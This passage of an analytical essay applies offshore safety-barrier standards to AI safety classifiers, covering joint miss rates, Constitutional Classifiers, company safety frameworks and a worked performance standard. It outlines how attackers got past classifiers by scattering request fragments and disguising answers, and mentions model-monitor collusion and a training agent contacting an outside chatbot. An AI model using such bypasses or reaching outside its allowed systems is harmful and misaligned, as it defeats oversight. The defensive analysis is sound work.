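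Automated graders decided which answers were harmful. They made enough errors that small differences between the weaker safeguards are unreliable, but not enough to explain the gap between 74% and 3%. The separate classifier's result depended on the attack. When another language model wrote and revised the prompts, 19% succeeded against it, using one-thirtieth of the search budget.

### Independence of the verifier

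In the offshore industry, "independent" can also describe the person who checks a barrier. British law requires operators to have independent and competent people verify their safety critical elements. This is separate from whether the barriers are independent of each other. Two valves from the same faulty batch may fail together even if the inspector is impartial.

Language models often help check classifiers, and they may make the same mistakes as the systems they check. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

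Goel and colleagues found that judges also favoured models from other companies if those models made similar mistakes. In one example, the judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

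The formula for joint misses shows how this could distort a classifier's test. Suppose a language model labels a test set containing 1,000 violating items and fails to recognise 5% of them. The classifier's true miss rate is 10%.

| Overlap between labeller and classifier | Items labelled violating | Of these, missed by the classifier | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 950 | 95 | 10% |
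| Correlation of 0.3 | 950 | about 75 | 7.9% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |

The measured rate is still right if the labeller's errors are independent of the classifier's. But when both miss the same violation, the test doesn't count it as a miss. An operator should therefore avoid using the same base model for the classifier and the labeller. People should also check a sample of the items that both labelled harmless, because the uncounted violations would be among them.

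### Anthropic's shared signals

Separating two barriers can also make them weaker. In the first Constitutional Classifiers design, the output classifier could not see the request. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers hid harmful requests by scattering pieces of them through harmless text, such as a computer program, and telling the model to reassemble them. The attackers also got the model to disguise its answers, for example by using innocent names for chemicals. A single prompt could therefore get past both classifiers.

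These methods made the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one method reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. Even so, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with the exchange classifier. This removed a separate check but gave a better view of the conversation, and the rate of serious weaknesses roughly halved.

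The final Constitutional Classifiers++ system also uses the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it generates text. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

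In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. This setup adds about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier did.

The probe also improved accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get harmful information. Fewer attacks got past the probe paired with a separate classifier than got past two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the separate classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. All three had learned from the same kind of training data, so using different signals seems to have made their errors less alike.

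The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which tends to inflate the result, although equal weights worked almost as well. They also measured the correlation between the classifiers' scores rather than counting the attacks that both missed.

The added dependency creates three risks. Engineers have to retrain and retest the probe for each new protected model, because the activations change. A prompt that puts the model into an unusual internal state might weaken both the model's refusals and the probe. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, it never reaches the separate classifier.

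Alotaibi and Ahmed provide some evidence for the second risk. One of their probes distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but on Vicuna it blocked none of the prompts that the automated search had designed to beat it. On the model that refused more often, it blocked 49%. These results may not apply to Anthropic's probe, which is much more complex. It uses every layer of the model and keeps checking as the answer develops.

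The probe sharing hardware with the model is less of a concern, because if the hardware fails, the model stops producing answers and there is nothing for the probe to check. A separate classifier on its own server can fail while the model keeps answering.

The dependency seems worth accepting, because the final system withstood paid attackers well and cost little to run. But the separate classifier cannot catch what the probe fails to pass on, so an operator should count the two as one barrier when calculating risk.

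### Barriers that get in each other's way

One barrier can also weaken another while both are working as designed. Human review is the barrier most likely to be weakened this way, because every classifier sends its false alarms to the same people.

In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 1,095 requests a day, 95 of them correctly, and five reviewers could handle about 1,100. Suppose the same numbers apply to posts on a platform, which then adds a second classifier. Together, the two classifiers flag 2,000 posts a day, 99 of them correctly. If posts stay visible until someone reviews them, and reviewers take them in random order, they will get through 55% of the flags each day. They will remove about 54 violating posts, compared with 95 before, so the platform will be less safe even though detection has improved.

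The platform could hold flagged posts until review, but the backlog would grow by about 900 posts a day. Reviewing the highest-scoring posts first would help if the scores were good enough. Reviewers might also work faster, which could make their decisions less accurate. A performance standard should limit the total number of flags from all classifiers, because each classifier can stay within its own limit while the reviewers fall further behind.

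Alotaibi and Ahmed found a different interaction in their set of seven safeguards. They sent it 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Tested individually, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so they can affect the input the others receive and how the model responds. The separate classifier alone refused 26 of the harmless prompts, yet provided nearly all the protection.

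An effective barrier can also hide a fault in the next one. If an input classifier blocks almost every harmful request, the output classifier rarely has anything to catch, and its logs look much the same whether it works or not. The operator needs to test the output classifier separately with harmful answers, much as an offshore crew tests a valve that hasn't been needed in an emergency.

### Judging independence

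Independence means the same thing for classifiers' hosting, power and configuration as it does offshore. Engineers can check it by disconnecting shared components, and they can estimate the risk of barriers failing together with the same methods, including a beta factor if necessary.

The independence criterion has to change before it can apply to misses. An offshore engineer who finds no significant common cause may treat two barriers as separate and multiply their failure probabilities. A classifier operator can't do that, because classifiers with nothing in common may still miss the same difficult items. The operator should measure the joint miss rate instead of claiming independence.

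Whether two classifiers miss the same items is fairly easy to measure if the operator has enough labelled items. The operator can run both classifiers on the same 1,000 violating items and count those that both miss. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, independent classifiers would both miss about five items, while classifiers whose misses had a correlation of 0.3 would both miss about 25. The operator can then estimate how many violations will get past both classifiers, provided the traffic resembles the test items.

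Like the ordinary miss rate, it does not predict what an attacker will achieve. Testers can only find that out by attacking the assembled system with all its barriers switched on.

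## A performance standard written out for one classifier

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published commitments about the safeguards on their most capable models. An operator can sort these commitments under the offshore criteria to see which requirements it could borrow for its own standard and which it would have to write from scratch.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It also promises access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, and a continuing search for jailbreaks, partly by rewarding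 people who find them.

The promise about robustness belongs mainly under survivability, because it concerns attackers. It includes a reference system but no method for comparing another classifier with it. The 2025 and 2026 versions of that system had very different thresholds, so a new classifier could be more robust than the 2026 version but less robust than the 2025 one. An inspector would need to know which version counts as "initial", how many people should attack the new classifier, and for how long.

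Anthropic also recommends that any developer of such models make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this recommendation itself but, because attackers adapt, does not guarantee it. Such an argument resembles an offshore safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss using safety cases for the most advanced AI systems.

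Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its safeguards and discusses how effective they are. If its practice later departs from that description, even temporarily, it has to report noteworthy cases, generally in the next report, so the public might learn of a classifier outage months after it ended. An offshore operator has to notify NOPSEMA of the barrier impairment itself.

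An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied safeguards more closely to deployment than the current one does. If a model had passed the relevant capability threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only after putting the required safeguards in place and repeating its capability assessment. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. The policy's main text gives no level of classifier performance below which Anthropic must withdraw a model.

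Plans from October 2024 give more engineering detail. Anthropic (2026) still publishes them on its policy page and describes them as non-binding. They have four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower classifiers that examine conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. The answer classifier updates its score as the model writes. If engineers cannot block a new jailbreak immediately, they can change the model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits, which is a planned substitute in the offshore sense.

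### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer in form to a performance standard. OpenAI first works out how a model could cause severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It then chooses safeguards for each route to that harm, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a threshold for the result. A Safeguards Report maps the routes to the safeguards, much as a bow-tie diagram does, and assesses the remaining risk.

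The framework contains no actual thresholds for safeguards. An appendix suggests some measures, which OpenAI presents only as illustrations:

- the precision and recall of monitoring, which are the share of flags that are correct and the share of violations caught
- agreed response times for human monitoring teams, and how well the teams have kept to them
- how often attackers succeed with given resources
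- the time taken to patch a newly discovered jailbreak

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, criticizes the sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is fair criticism of the public text, which commits OpenAI to setting thresholds but doesn't show whether they will be strict.

If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase,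 and remain more protective than the other developer. A firewall's rating, by contrast, depends on the fire that could reach it, not on what a neighbouring platform has installed.

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework two weeks later, when it designated Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* relates the company's practices to Californian law and to the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, including their code of practice. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

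In November 2026 OpenAI published a further document, on managing risk from training to deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists its main commitments. When employees use new models, OpenAI runs its cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers in the same configuration as for the public. For models still in research, a central system can stop all output within 35 seconds of an order. Output from the most advanced research models also stops if the central system goes down.

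The 35 seconds are counted from the order, just as the 60 seconds in the offshore isolation standard are counted from detection. The 日本時事新聞 report describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. A faster stop would shorten only the last step, so a standard for the whole response also needs a limit on how long people may take to decide.

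### The commitments by criterion

A dash in this table means that the document sets no requirement under that heading. In the last column, it means that the news report mentions no requirement.

| Criterion | Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's 2024 plans (non-binding) | OpenAI's framework | 日本時事新聞 on OpenAI's November document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Classifiers for chemical and biological weapons | Real-time checks on prompts and answers | A measure and a threshold for each safeguard; response times (example only) | Classifiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons |
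| Coverage | Access controls for users with exemptions | Vetting of partners who need adjusted safeguards | – | Same classifiers for staff as for the public |
| Availability | – | – | – | Research output stops if the stopping system fails |
| Reliability | – | Regular updates to the classifiers | Precision and recall (example only) | – |
| Survivability | At least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | Rapid response to new jailbreaks | Attack success for given resources; time to patch (examples only) | – |
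| Independence | – | Four layers, each meant to catch what earlier ones let through | Allow for a model colluding with its monitors (possible response) | Four layers, so that others can act if one fails |
| Response to a shortfall | Report noteworthy deviations | Stronger instructions until a patch is ready | Review whether safeguards are sufficient | Investigate, and disclose where possible and appropriate |

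Availability is the emptiest row. Its only entry is for a system that stops research models, not a classifier. None of the commitments limits how often a classifier may be down or specifies what happens to a request that gets no verdict. Both companies may have internal targets for this, but a company could keep its public promise of a robust classifier while letting every request through unchecked whenever its servers were overloaded.

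The gap is odd because, for models with high capabilities, OpenAI's framework already requires on-call staff around the clock to respond to security incidents. OpenAI could add a similar requirement for classifiers without much difficulty.

The entries under independence describe how the companies intend their layers to work, but none commits a company to measuring how often two layers miss the same request.

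### The standard

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot that receives a million requests a day. About 10,000 requests a year, or 27 a day, violate a written policy by asking for help with biological weapons. One classifier screens the requests, and another screens the answers. The standard below is for the request classifier. In this first draft, a request goes through to the chatbot if the classifier gives no verdict in time.

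All the numbers are illustrative. Offshore, they would come from the operator's formal safety assessment, which identifies possible major accidents and estimates their likelihood and severity. NOPSEMA also expects the operator to show that no other practicable option could reasonably reduce the risk further. The invented company would likewise have to explain why it accepts 95% detection when a slower model or a lower threshold might achieve 97%.

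| Line | Requirement | Evidence | If not met | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: speed | A verdict within one second for 99.9% of requests | Times in the log | Add servers or limit new users | Yes |
| Functionality: action | The chatbot withholds its answer to 99% of flagged requests | Testers send known violating requests through the finished product | Suspend the affected app until engineers fix it | Yes |
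| Functionality: false alarms | Flags on at most 0.05% of harmless requests | Reviewers label a random sample of flags | Adjust the threshold or retrain, then repeat the miss test | Yes, given agreed labels |
| Coverage | 98% of violating requests reach the classifier | Inventory of routes; counts of requests received and scored | Connect the route within a week or close it | In part |
| Availability | The classifier is ready for 99.5% of violating requests | A test request every minute; later scoring of stored requests | Restore the previous version; after ten minutes, hold all requests | Yes, as an estimate |
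| Reliability | 95% detection, so a miss rate of at most 5% | At most 8 misses in 300 new test requests | Lower the threshold the same day, then retrain | In part |
| Survivability: surge | The same speed at ten times normal traffic for 48 hours | Engineers replay stored traffic | Limit requests per user | Yes |
| Survivability: attack | Ten experienced attackers find no general method in 100 hours each | Paid attacks every six months | Strengthen the chatbot's instructions at once; block the method within 24 hours | In part |
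| Survivability: methods nobody has tried | Not filled | – | – | No |
| Independence: shared causes | No single fault disables both classifiers | Engineers disconnect shared components in turn | Hold requests until one classifier is working | Yes |
| Independence: joint misses | The two classifiers together miss at most 2% of violating exchanges | Both score the same labelled requests and answers | Count them as one barrier | In part |
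| Harm prevented | Not filled | – | – | No |

A classifier passes the miss test if it misses eight or fewer of the 300 requests. One with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 15 on average and have only about a 3% chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. To be likely to pass, the company therefore needs a classifier considerably better than the standard, or a larger test.

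The limit on false alarms lets the classifier flag about 500 harmless requests a day, and only about 5% of flags would be correct. This false alarm rate is realistic, since Anthropic's final system of 2026 refused the same share of ordinary traffic. Many of the 500 would probably come from students and scientists with ordinary questions about microbes, which is one reason to offer exemptions like Anthropic's. The company should count requests from exempt users separately, because a growing list of exemptions would otherwise look like a fault in coverage.

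Several responses to a shortfall come from the companies' own documents. Strengthening the instructions is the substitute Anthropic described in 2024, and the 24-hour limit applies to a measure OpenAI suggested, the time taken to patch a jailbreak. The standard should also name someone on duty who can order each response, because a company that had to call a committee meeting first might easily miss the 24-hour limit.

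The Energy Institute's guidelines treat impaired elements, deviations from a performance standard, and bypasses separately, and the same distinctions help with a classifier. A crashed server is an impairment, and engineers should repair it. Keeping the chatbot running after the classifier fails its miss test is a deviation, which somebody has to assess and approve for a limited time. Switching off the classifier for a trusted laboratory is a bypass, which needs a named approver and an end date even though nothing is broken.

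### The combined result

Four of the lines describe what has to go right before the request classifier can stop a violating request. The request must reach the classifier, the classifier must be ready, it must flag the request, and the chatbot must then withhold the answer. With each line exactly at its limit:

share stopped = 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 91.7%

About 8.3% of violating requests pass, rather than the 5% expected from the miss rate alone. Of the year's 10,000 violating requests, about 830 get through instead of 500.

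| Stage | Violating requests that pass here | Extra requests stopped if the company halves this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the classifier | 200 | 94 |
| Classifier not ready | 49 | 23 |
| Classifier missed the request | about 488 | 241 |
| Flagged, but the chatbot answered | about 93 | 46 |

Improving the model would help most in this example, but even a model that never missed anything would leave 3.5% of violating requests unstopped because of the other three failures.

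The table also supports changing the draft so that the system fails closed. It would then stop the 49 requests that arrive when the classifier isn't ready, and the total would rise to 92.2%. If the same faults affected harmless requests equally often, about 5,000 of them a day would have to wait. That delay seems acceptable when the risk is biological weapons.

Holding requests would not help with a hidden fault such as a mistyped threshold, which only the test requests would reveal.

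### When multiplying is valid

The calculation is exact if the company measures each percentage among the violating requests that reached that stage, even if the four failures are not independent. The company must therefore measure the 95% among violating requests that reached a working classifier, and the 99% among those that the classifier flagged.

The company will probably measure the percentages on different groups of requests. Coverage is the most obvious problem, because engineers can count all requests much more easily than violating ones. Suppose 2% of all traffic comes through an old app that isn't connected to the classifier. If people seeking help with weapons discover this, 20% of violating requests might arrive that way. Coverage of violating requests would then be 80%, and the share stopped would fall to about 75%, while coverage of all traffic would still be 98%.

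The company can also count a failure twice. If testers measure detection by sending requests through the finished product and checking for an answer, their 95% already includes failures to block. Multiplying by 99% to account for those failures again would give 91.7% instead of the correct 92.6%. The standard should state where each test begins and ends.

Uncertainty also adds up across the lines. If the company is 95% confident of each of the four minimums, the chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 20%. The company needs stronger evidence for each line before it can claim 95% confidence in the combined 91.7%.

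The 8.3% is a share of requests, not of people. Someone using the unconnected app would get past the classifier every time, while someone using the main app might never do so. The figure also does not measure the share of violating requests that receive a harmful answer, because the model may refuse and the answer classifier may catch what the first one missed. To estimate that share, the company would also need the result from the line on joint misses, because the two classifiers may miss some of the same requests.

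### The lines without a verifiable requirement

The company can verify coverage only for the routes it knows about. Comparing the number of requests received with the number scored would reveal a listed app with a missing connection to the classifier, but not an unlisted app. If somebody stole the model and ran it on another computer, none of the requests would reach the classifier. Anthropic's recommendations treat theft as a separate route to catastrophe for this reason, and protection against it belongs in a security standard.

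The reliability line depends on test requests written by experts, which may not resemble what real attackers send. Real requests can also be ambiguous. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same question about how a virus spreads, and the classifier's only input is the text. The experts can still agree on how the policy applies to that text, so the miss rate can be verified against their labels.

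The attack test supports an estimate only for attackers similar to those in the test, so the line for methods nobody has tried stays empty. The 24-hour limit on blocking a new method is more useful, because the company can rehearse the response with a method its own testers have kept secret.

Joint misses have the same weakness, because an attacker will look for wordings outside the set of exchanges used in the test.

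Harm prevented is the most important of the unfilled lines. Offshore engineers can estimate the size of a fire from how quickly the valves close, but nobody has a comparable way to convert 830 unstopped requests into a number of attacks. Most of these requests might come from curious people who would never build anything, but a single answer might solve the one problem holding back a capable group. The company could rank its test requests by how much a detailed answer would help an attacker and set a lower miss rate for the most dangerous ones. Experts could check that ranking, although it would still depend on their judgement of what attackers lack.
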